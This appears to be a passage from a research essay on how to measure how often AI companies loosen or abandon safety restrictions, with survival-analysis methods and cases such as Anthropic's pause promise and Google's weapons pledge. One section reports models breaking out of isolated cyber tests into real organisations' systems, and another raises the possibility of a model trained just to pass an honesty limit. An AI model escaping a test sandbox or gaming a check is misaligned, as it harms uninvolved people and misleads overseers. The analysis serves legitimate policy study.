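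Cartel durations don't apply directly to AI safety agreements. A successful cartel makes its members richer as a group, so they have a shared reason to repair it after a quarrel. AI developers may have no such reason to repair a safety agreement, because most of the benefit goes to outsiders. The agreement should therefore be more fragile than a cartel unless someone else enforces it. But AI companies can usually make such promises openly, which is an advantage over members of an illegal cartel, who have to hide their meetings and can't ask a court to enforce their agreement.

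The small number of cases is a more serious obstacle. Suppose researchers found 3 abandonments in 25 rule-years, which is also a hazard of 12 per cent. If the endings were independent, this result would be compatible with a true hazard of about 2 to 35 per cent. For the 81 cartels, the equivalent range is about 10 to 15 per cent. Three endings would also be too few to separate the effects of cost, enforcement and competition. The assumption of independence is wrong in any case, because the same few companies write the rules.

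No one can assign AI restrictions at random, as Jensen and Miller did with vouchers, unless a regulator agrees to do it. A company could, however, measure what a restriction costs by switching off a feature for a randomly chosen tenth of its customers and tracking how much less they spent and how much less they used the product. That would give a better estimate of lost revenue than a manager's guess, but it would miss people who never signed up and wouldn't show whether the company would keep the restriction.

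Rapid changes in AI would also make its restrictions harder to study. Jensen and Miller could assume that a bag of rice was worth much the same to a household in September as in April. OpenAI gave up little by keeping a language model off the web in 2021, when *WebGPT* was a research project, but it would give up far more by applying the same restriction to its products now that it sells agents that work online. Levenstein and Suslow had to adjust for one major change in the conditions cartels faced, the tougher enforcement after 1995. A study of AI restrictions might have to adjust for every generation of models, and with so few rules in each generation, it would be hard to tell whether a rule had weakened with age or because the technology had changed.

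## How to build a reference class and a coding scheme

To calculate how often restrictions are abandoned, researchers must first decide which restrictions to count. OpenAI's rule against live internet access during training is a company promise, a response to an accident and a limit on a valuable technology. If companies drop most of their promises within five years while governments keep most arms treaties for decades, the rule will seem likely to be dropped when compared with other company promises but likely to last when compared with treaties.

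Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek points out that the probability of an event can change depending on how people classify it. He argues that this is a problem for those who define probability as a degree of belief, although many philosophers think it affects only those who define it as a frequency. Someone whose personal opinion is that OpenAI's rule has a 30 per cent chance of lasting five years still had to decide which earlier rules to learn from.

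Real figures show how much the choice can matter. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. The table, calculated from Zhu's counts, gives the share of existing commitments that developers weakened, removed or moved to another document when they revised a framework.

| Class | Commitments weakened, removed or moved |
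|---|---|
| Seven developers, 12 revisions | 43% (230 of 536) |
| Anthropic, 2 revisions | 73% (103 of 142) |
| Google DeepMind, 2 revisions | 32% (23 of 72) |
| xAI, 4 revisions | 25% (43 of 175) |

Anthropic's figure would fall to 53 per cent if it included a smaller revision that Zhu traced separately. A weakened commitment may still be in force, so these figures aren't abandonment rates. They also count revisions instead of years, and one of xAI's four revisions came ten days after the draft it replaced.

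The source of the cases can also affect the results. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems, which are products rather than restrictions. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems. Ethical concerns contributed in 81 of these cases, and a shortage of money, time or expertise in 4. They also surveyed people who build AI, who described 17 projects that their organisations had dropped or, in their opinion, should have dropped. Ethical concerns were a factor in 3 of those, and shortages in 9. The database collects public controversies, and 85 per cent of its abandoned systems had already launched, whereas the people surveyed mostly described projects that never launched.

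### What a broad class gains and loses

A class that included every burdensome limit on technology might contain hundreds of cases, some with decades of history. If actors had abandoned 100 of 300 restrictions, the underlying rate of abandonment would probably be between 28 and 39 per cent. If they had abandoned 4 of 12, it could easily be anywhere from 14 to 61 per cent.

The drawback of a broad reference class is that its average may not describe any particular kind of restriction. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists land mines, airships, fracking and dietary restrictions among its possible cases, none of which the group has investigated. An average for that list would combine decisions by religious households with decisions by defence ministries. Restrictions also end in different ways, since a company can quickly rewrite its own policy but a legislature has to hold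 a vote.

A narrow class, such as AI companies' promises about when they will stop training a model, contains cases with similar causes. But the cases are few and all recent, and most come from the same companies. If researchers keep adding conditions to make the class more similar to OpenAI's rule, it will eventually contain only that rule.

More cases help with some questions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for people who make predictions about many cases at once, but can't solve it for a single case. So researchers may be able to predict how many of 200 company rules will survive, and which kinds will survive most often, without being able to say much about OpenAI's.

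A sensible compromise is to include only restrictions that the same kind of actor could end in the same way, and to record the remaining differences as variables. Researchers should also choose one broader and one narrower class in advance and publish the rates for all three. Rates of 30, 35 and 40 per cent would mean that the choice of class hardly matters, while rates of 15, 40 and 70 per cent would mean that the result depends heavily on it.

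### One clause, one actor, one start date

Each unit in the reference class should be one clause, as it applies to one actor from one start date, because a company can drop one promise from its safety policy and keep the rest. Zhu traced 69 commitments in a single version of Anthropic's policy. If five companies sign the same pledge, that counts as five units, because each company could break it independently.

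*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes Microsoft's promise to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Coders should count this sentence as two clauses, because Microsoft could resume development and still hold back the product.

The start date is the day the restriction first applied to the actor. For a written policy, this is the day of publication, and a new version with the same obligation doesn't change it. Otherwise, a company that reworded its policy every year would never have a restriction recorded as older than a year. The start date of an informal restriction can be hard to identify. For geoengineering, AI Impacts gives both 1974, when someone proposed it, and 2006, when scientists broke the taboo on studying it.

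The study should include only written clauses that state what the actor won't do, in circumstances an outsider could recognise. Some well-known promises would fail this test. METR counts NVIDIA among the companies with conditions for halting development because NVIDIA describes "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". But NVIDIA decides what is necessary, so it is hard to imagine an event that would clearly break the promise.

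Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest was 34 per cent. These scores measure what the documents promise, and a company with a poor document may still behave well. Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers use vague phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. When a promise leaves the decision to the company, coders can rarely tell whether the company has kept it. Researchers should publish a list of the clauses they exclude for vagueness, because a company under pressure may prefer promises that are too vague to break.

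Five years is a reasonable follow-up period, with a check at least once a year. The coders should compare saved copies of each text rather than rely on company announcements. Zhu found that when developers described their own revisions, they failed to identify 64 per cent of the changes that mattered, or 30 per cent if a vague mention counts. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version label. In one case, Meta changed its framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

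### What to record

The table shows a scheme small enough for two coders to apply to a hundred clauses. Its thresholds are arbitrary.

| Variable | Levels | When to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness cost | Under 1%, 1–5%, or over 5% of yearly revenue | At adoption |
| Form | Voluntary, contract, or law | Every year |
| Enforcement | None, internal only, outside inspection, or outside penalties | Every year |
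| Unbound rivals | None, one or two, or three or more | Every year |
| Visibility of harm | None reported, disputed or narrowly avoided, or widely reported | Every year |
| Outcome | Kept, loosened, suspended, abandoned, or restored | Every year, with the date of any change |

An unbound rival is a company that could offer whatever the clause forbids and has no similar restriction. The number of unbound rivals can change quickly, as can most of the other variables. The safety frameworks, for example, began as voluntary documents. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB 53, now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. According to Zhu, the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Coders who recorded only a clause's form at adoption would misclassify these clauses in all later years.

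In an invented example, a translation company promises on 1 March 2024 that its AI won't interpret police interviews unless a human interpreter is present. If the promise still covers every interview a year later, and nobody has found a breach, the outcome is *kept*. If the company drops the requirement only for traffic offences, the outcome is *loosened*. If it lifts the requirement for six weeks during an interpreters' strike and says when it will return, the outcome is *suspended*.

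The outcome is *abandoned* once the AI can interpret any interview alone and the company has set no date for the rule's return. If the company later requires interpreters again, the outcome is *restored*, and a new period begins. Researchers also need a rule for suspensions that never end, such as treating any that last more than a year as abandonments from their first day.

Researchers could use Zhu's test for the loosened category. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Zhu ranks the strength of obligations from "will" down through "intend to" and "may" to recommendations. If a revision strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another, Zhu records it as weakened and flags it. That rule makes weakening look more common, but other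 researchers can exclude the flagged cases. Doing so lowers the share of changes that weakened existing commitments only from 75 to 70 per cent.

Chappidi and Singh left out systems that organisations later reinstated. This suited their question about why projects end, but the same rule in a study of restrictions would leave out every restriction that was dropped and later restored.

Coders also need a way to record that they don't know. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. They split eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if it had published enough evidence that it met the indicator. The average score was 52 per cent overall and 17 per cent for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model),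 where eleven companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have kept promises without saying so publicly. Scoring silence as zero, as they do, is a fair way to judge how much companies disclose, but it would exaggerate failure in a study of abandonment. Such a study would do better to record the outcome as unknown and treat the clause as last seen in force on the date of the latest good evidence.

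The results also include promises that were easy to keep. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, many of them because they made no models that produce either. These promises would belong in the category requiring the least sacrifice in a study of usefulness pressure.

### Hiding the outcome from the people who estimate cost

To keep the cost coders from learning the outcomes, one person should collect business plans, sales forecasts and news reports dated before the rule took effect, and remove company names where possible. Two coders should then estimate the cost separately from those documents. Different people should record the outcomes.

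Coders will still recognise famous cases. They can note which ones, and researchers can repeat the analysis without them. An AI model used as a coder has the same weakness if its training data include later news.

Many safety clauses apply only if a certain condition is met, so an estimate of their cost has to account for how likely that is. Suppose a developer promises to delay any model that reaches a dangerous capability until it has better safeguards. Before adoption, analysts estimate a 10 per cent chance each year that a model will reach that capability, expect a delay of six months, and think the model would earn $2 billion a year. The expected cost is 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $100 million a year.

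### Did the coders agree?

Two coders will agree on some cases by luck. If each of them flipped a coin to label restrictions as costly or cheap, they would still agree about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each rate half of 50 restrictions as costly and agree on 40 of the 50. Their observed agreement is 80 per cent and chance agreement is 50 per cent, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

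Two members of Wang's team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, which the team calls "substantial agreement". If each gave points at about the rate seen in the final scores, chance alone would produce about 50 per cent agreement and kappa would be roughly 0.5, which researchers usually call moderate. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague promises, and all four researchers discussed each disputed score before settling it.

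High raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every case belongs in one category. In one of Zhu's checks, new runs of an AI model recoded 249 disputed rows and matched the existing codes 93 per cent of the time on whether a change was material. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, was only 0.43, because 93 per cent of the rows were material and coders could agree on most of them by always answering "material". The same problem will affect the coding of abandonment if it is rare.

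Agreement was much better on a more varied sample of 50 commitments, for which two other AI models recorded outcomes such as strengthened or weakened. Their agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.92. This suggests that coders can apply the categories consistently, but no human coded the commitments independently of Zhu. All the models were versions of Claude, which Anthropic makes, and Anthropic's policies were among those they coded. Models with similar training could also make the same mistakes, which would inflate their agreement. Zhu has published the materials so that others can repeat the check.

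### Restrictions that outlast the study

Suppose researchers have followed eight restrictions that began on different dates. Companies abandoned three of them, in years 1, 3 and 6. The other five were still in force when the researchers last checked, in years 2, 4, 5, 8 and 8. What share of restrictions like these survive past year 6?

If the researchers counted every unfinished case as a survivor, they would get 5 out of 8, or 63 per cent. But nobody knows whether the restrictions last seen in years 2, 4 and 5 reached year 6. If they left those three out, they would get 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent, and would discard the information that all three had survived for years.

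The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* includes each restriction for as long as researchers could observe it. Each time a company abandons a restriction, the researchers calculate what share of those still under observation survived that moment, then multiply the shares together.

| Year of abandonment | Under observation just before | Share that survived | Estimated survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7/8 | 88% |
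| 3 | 6 | 5/6 | 73% |
| 6 | 3 | 2/3 | 49% |

By year 3, one restriction had ended and the researchers could no longer track another, so six remained. Three remained by year 6. The result is 7/8 × 5/6 × 2/3, or 49 per cent.

This calculation assumes that restrictions whose outcome is unknown are as likely to last as those researchers can still observe. The assumption is reasonable when the outcome is unknown only because the restriction began recently, but doubtful when a company stopped publishing its policy, perhaps because it was about to drop it. In the worst case, companies abandoned all three restrictions with unknown outcomes right after the last observation, and only 2 out of 8, or 25 per cent, survived past year 6.

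Even if the assumption holds, eight cases are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95 per cent range around the 49 per cent estimate runs from about 8 to 82 per cent.

### Separating cost from enforcement

A survival curve shows how long restrictions last but not why some last longer than others. Researchers could draw separate curves for expensive and cheap restrictions, but the two groups may also differ in enforcement. In this invented example, regulators enforce most of the expensive restrictions and few of the cheap ones. A rule-year is one restriction in force for one year.

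| | Expensive | Cheap |
|---|---|---|
| No outside enforcement | 10 abandoned in 50 rule-years (20%) | 20 in 200 (10%) |
| Outside enforcement | 8 in 200 (4%) | 1 in 50 (2%) |
| All | 18 in 250 (7.2%) | 21 in 250 (8.4%) |

The bottom row makes expensive restrictions look slightly safer. But at each level of enforcement, companies abandon them twice as often as cheap ones.

With five variables, a table like this would have hundreds of cells, most of them empty. The proportional hazards model that Levenstein and Suslow applied to cartels avoids this problem because it needs only one multiplier per variable. In the example, the cost multiplier is 2 for expensive restrictions and the enforcement multiplier is 0.2 for enforced ones. If the baseline is 10 per cent, an expensive and enforced restriction has a hazard of 10 × 2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent.

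To estimate the multipliers, researchers compare each abandoned restriction with the others that were in force at the same age. Suppose ten restrictions have reached their third year and differ only in that four are expensive. If cost made no difference, the chance that the next one abandoned was expensive would be 4 in 10. If expensive restrictions had twice the hazard, the chance would be 8 in 14, or 57 per cent. A computer finds the multipliers that make the observed sequence of abandonments most probable.

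The model can adjust only for what the coders recorded, so unrecorded support from a founder could still hide part of the effect of cost. The simple version also assumes each multiplier is the same in all circumstances. If cost mattered only where enforcement was weak, a single cost multiplier would be wrong whether enforcement was weak or strong.

The precision of the estimates depends mainly on the number of abandonments, and restrictions that survive add much less. Suppose half the restrictions are burdensome, and at any given time a burdensome restriction still in force is twice as likely to be abandoned as a light one. Researchers would need about 65 abandonments to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If companies abandon a third of their restrictions during the study, researchers would have to follow nearly 200. With 36 restrictions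 and 12 abandonments, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 22 per cent, so a finding of "no clear effect" would be very weak evidence that there is no difference.

Adding variables requires more cases. A common rule of thumb is ten abandonments per variable, or 50 for the five in the scheme. Using several clauses from the same company also raises the number of cases needed, because their outcomes may be correlated. If the correlation within companies were 0.5, 60 clauses from 12 companies would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

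### A first cohort

A manageable place to start would be every clause about halting development or deployment in the safety frameworks published by 28 February 2025. Zhu's list shows that twelve developers had published a framework by then, from Anthropic in September 2023 to NVIDIA in February 2025. Each clause would have five years of follow-up, so follow-up for the last would end in February 2030.

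Some of the clauses METR quotes are easier to check than others. xAI said it would deploy only models that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, promised to pause further development of a model's capabilities if it couldn't achieve the necessary security. Google DeepMind listed conditions under which it would consider a risk acceptable, but introduced them with "for example", so it could accept a risk for other reasons.

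METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, which suggests about 17 clauses. But METR compared the versions in force in December 2025, and at least three of those are later than the cut-off, so the coders would have to work from the earlier texts.

The reference class should include versions of a restriction that a company had already replaced by February 2025. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build larger models outstripped its safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which Zhu records as a weakening. A list of the clauses in force in February 2025 would omit the original commitment. This case should probably be coded as "loosened", because the version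 in force in 2025 still promised to pause training in some circumstances.

For each clause, the coders should record whether the condition for halting has occurred. If no model ever reaches the dangerous capability, the company can keep its promise until 2030 without delaying anything. Because of the pressure Karnofsky described, the coders should also look for test results from outsiders.

Researchers could use a cohort this small to draw a rough survival curve and test the coding rules, but not to measure the effect of cost. They could add the frameworks' other commitments, such as those on security and outside testing, but these would come from the same twelve companies. Adding other companies would help more, perhaps smaller AI developers or firms in another industry that publish similar promises.

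Researchers should publish the scheme first, use the changes up to that date to practise the coding, and reserve later ones for the test.

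## AI restrictions that were loosened, dropped or delayed

Anthropic's promise to pause is the best-documented case of an AI company dropping a potentially very costly restriction, because the company and the man who led the change explained it at length. In September 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards. It promised that if its models were about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development and release until they were.

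Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do the work of a large, first-rate research team, but only in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when a pause would probably lose the most business.

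In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Every company can do that, so the clarification adds no restriction.

Anthropic has not given a figure for what a pause would cost. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is a personal account of the rewrite by Karnofsky, who led it. He wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the safeguards for those thresholds to include protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

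Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. If there was a 30 per cent chance of a pause in a given year, and a pause would have lost a quarter of that revenue, the expected cost was 7.5 per cent of revenue, or $1.5 billion. Both the chance of a pause and the share of revenue lost are guesses. The rule probably looked much cheaper in 2023, when Anthropic was a smaller company and the higher thresholds were several generations of models away. Its cost then rose, and Karnofsky, who was inside the company, had been pushing to loosen it for about a year. People who see usefulness pressure as a tendency would expect that sequence.

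Anthropic (2026) justified the new version by saying that tests couldn't clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it didn't make sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reports the remark.

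### Too expensive, or badly designed?

Karnofsky himself offers the best rival explanation, which is that the old rule had design flaws. The target for ASL-3, the level Anthropic activated in May 2025, was hard but achievable, and he thinks it drove the company to make its models much harder to misuse. The next targets were so far out of reach that staff could only make small improvements or try ideas that were unlikely to work. The rule also pressured the company to conclude that its models weren't dangerous.

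Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alerted the world, because he expects a long "grey zone" in which nobody can make a convincing case that the risk is low or that it is high. More than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high.

If he is right, even a company that didn't care about money might have rewritten the rule. But much of his argument assumes that competitors would carry on during a pause. He also wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because he thinks very costly safety rules provoke a backlash. Concern about lost business therefore did influence the decision, though perhaps not for the sake of profit.

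In the rewrite, Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had put in place "at reasonable costs", and dropped the promise that might have stopped its work for years. This fits the comparative reading, and both decisions came from the same company on the same day. However, this single comparison can't separate the effect of cost from that of feasibility, because the dropped promise was also vaguer and part of it may have been impossible to keep. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest standard for protecting models from theft is "currently not possible".

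Anthropic had also weakened the promise before 2026. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was on track to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. A researcher who recorded only the 2026 rewrite would miss this loosening 16 months earlier.

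Some people thought the promise was firmer than that. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, an online forum, one critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he never expected voluntary policies to cause a substantial pause. Even before the rewrite, GovAI's analysts also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the company gave up a promise it would probably have broken. That supports the claim about usefulness pressure, but it makes February 2026 a somewhat arbitrary date for the failure.

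### Pause pledges at other companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, concluded in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June and organised under 37 indicators.

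Fewer reviewers contributed to that finding than the size of the panel suggests. Not every expert graded every area, and the institute attributes the detailed criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to one reviewer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute and several reviewers were already very worried about advanced AI. Their worry could have affected how harshly they graded, but anyone can check the finding by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

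The reviewer objected that OpenAI's framework allows requirements to change depending on what competitors do. OpenAI introduced that provision in April 2025, six months after Anthropic broadened its own exception and ten months before Anthropic dropped the pause promise. Companies that write such clauses are telling the public in advance that competition may loosen their rules. This is good evidence that the pressure exists, though a company could include a clause and never use it. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the rival explanation is that they were simply redrafting their rules to remove promises they no longer thought workable.

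### Three disputed launches

The Midas Project's cases, which Gallagher describes, mostly concern rules that stayed on paper while a company released a model that arguably broke them.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified its cybersecurity capability as "High". Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards under the company's framework against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Steven Adler and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

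Bad drafting is a plausible explanation, and drafts or emails from before the launch could confirm it. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so under its reading the safeguards depend on a finding it can't reliably make. The cost of a delay isn't known, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI chose this reading because it was cheaper.

xAI's rule was much clearer. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts for its users than when it only talks to them.

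Usefulness pressure could explain this release, since retraining a finished product takes time. But the model must have been nearly ready when xAI published the rule, so the company either hadn't checked the rule against its next release or never meant the rule to cover it. Either way, this suggests carelessness more than competition wearing down a restriction. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", apparently a slip for dishonesty.) A score so close to the limit may be a coincidence, or xAI may have trained the model to pass, in which case the rule had some effect.

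Google's case is the least certain. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google had carried out additional evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

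If Google carried out the additional evaluations, it may have kept its rule but failed to publish the results. If it didn't, following the rule might have delayed the launch by only about a week. A company might break a rule to avoid a week's delay because it is under intense pressure or because it doesn't take the rule seriously, and the public evidence fits both explanations.

No outside body could settle any of these disputes before the models went on sale. Under California's SB 53, a developer can choose which document it can be fined for breaking. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher found this document much thinner than the responsible scaling policy, with no binding safeguards. The framework also leaves out the pause promise. Anthropic says it wants its main policy to concentrate on the worst risks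 and deals with legal duties elsewhere.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted much longer than most of these rules. Google made the pledge in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. The true loss was smaller than the contract's value, because Google also lacked some of the necessary certifications and might well have lost to Amazon or Microsoft. Still, this is evidence that the pledge had a substantial cost more than six years before it ended, and such early evidence is rare among AI cases.

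Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They also said that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals.

An obvious explanation is that Google wanted military contracts. The best alternative is that opinion about military work had changed, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and fewer people inside or outside Google objected. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic has kept some limits. Reversals at around the same time fit both explanations, because the companies compete for the same contracts and the same wars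 could have changed opinion at all of them.

The pledge was already costly in 2018, so cost alone can't explain why it was dropped when it was. Either military work became more valuable or opposition to it weakened, and probably both happened. The pledge lasted six years and eight months, so it would count as kept in a study with a five-year deadline and as abandoned in one with a ten-year deadline.

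### Should cyber tests go online?

Security specialists have studied dangerous software in isolated environments for about a generation. In August 2026 some of them began to reconsider this practice, after models from at least three AI companies had reached the internet during tests and broken into real organisations' systems. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), the main argument for controlled internet access is that a sealed environment may hide what a model can really do. The main argument against it is that the model could harm people unconnected to the test.

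Isolation here leaves testers knowing less about the danger, so even someone who cared only about safety might want to loosen the rule. Commercial interests may matter too. One leading advocate of loosening it is Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, which tests AI models for developers. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) notes that Irregular's own configuration errors had let models reach the internet.

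Debate about a restriction doesn't show that it has been abandoned, and some safeguards became stricter in the meantime. Insurance Journal reported that OpenAI planned to monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely and to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. If testing companies do open their environments, researchers should record whether they add monitoring or other safeguards at the same time. If those safeguards are strong enough, the change could replace one restriction with another.

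### The European Union's delay

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or education. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect six days before that date moved the start to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. They also delayed the duties for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

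The European Commission argued, correctly, that companies needed technical standards in order to comply and that those standards weren't ready. But companies had also lobbied hard for more time. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. If missing standards were the main reason for the delay, the duties should begin on the new dates once the standards exist. If legislators postpone the duties again after the standards are ready, the cost to companies will be the better explanation.

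These duties had never applied, so the EU did not abandon a restriction that was in force. But it delayed rules that would burden many ordinary businesses and added bans that would barely affect most of them, as one would expect on the comparative reading. The new bans also target a harm that had already caused public anger. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, for example, criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images, including of minors. The bans may have succeeded because the harm was visible, because they barely affected most businesses, or both.

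### What the cases have in common

The table uses the coding scheme's outcomes where they fit. The last column gives a judgement of how far usefulness pressure explains what happened.

| Restriction | Outcome | Evidence of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause promise | Loosened in 2024 and far more in 2026 | Strong, but mixed with safety arguments |
| Pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | Loosened or abandoned | Moderate for OpenAI, weaker for the others |
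| OpenAI's misalignment safeguards | Disputed | Weak |
| xAI's 50 per cent limit | Breached once, later met | Weak |
| Google's evaluation rule | Unknown | Weak |
| Google's weapons pledge | Abandoned | Fairly strong |
| Isolated cyber tests | Under debate | Weak |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Delayed before they began | Moderate |

The evidence of pressure is strongest where companies openly rewrote their rules, because they had to give reasons, and several cited competitors. It is weaker where companies seem to have ignored a rule or read it narrowly, even though those cases look worse. A breach shows that a rule didn't bind the company, but it is little evidence of why without an estimate of what the company would have lost by complying.

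Anthropic's pause promise is still classed as "loosened" because two conditional promises to delay remain. A researcher who treated the promise to pause regardless of competitors as a separate clause could reasonably call that clause abandoned. Researchers would have to choose between these classifications before calculating any rate, since the choice changes the result for the most prominent case.

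Even with perfect coding, the list couldn't show how often rules are abandoned, because it includes only rules that were loosened, broken, postponed or challenged. Zhu's count of safety frameworks instead started from all the commitments in the earlier versions, and developers left more than half of those at least as strong. But many of the commitments that survived may have been easy to keep, so the count doesn't refute the claim about usefulness pressure.

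The institute's finding is closer to a rate. Four of the five companies in its index with published safety frameworks had retreated from pledges to pause. The five are not an independent random sample, because they are competitors that read one another's policies and wrote exceptions into their own that depend on what the others do. Even if they were, the true share could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

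## AI restrictions kept at a cost

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept two narrower restrictions that the Pentagon had told it to give up. Both were contract terms that barred the military from using Anthropic's Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows an appeal court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had already loosened its other terms for national security work. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products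 within 180 days. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that President Trump had also told every federal agency to stop using them.

Few AI restrictions have been tested this clearly. The Pentagon named the terms it wanted removed and set a deadline, and Anthropic could have ended the dispute by signing. Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and it had not changed its position by December.

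### Two courts, two explanations

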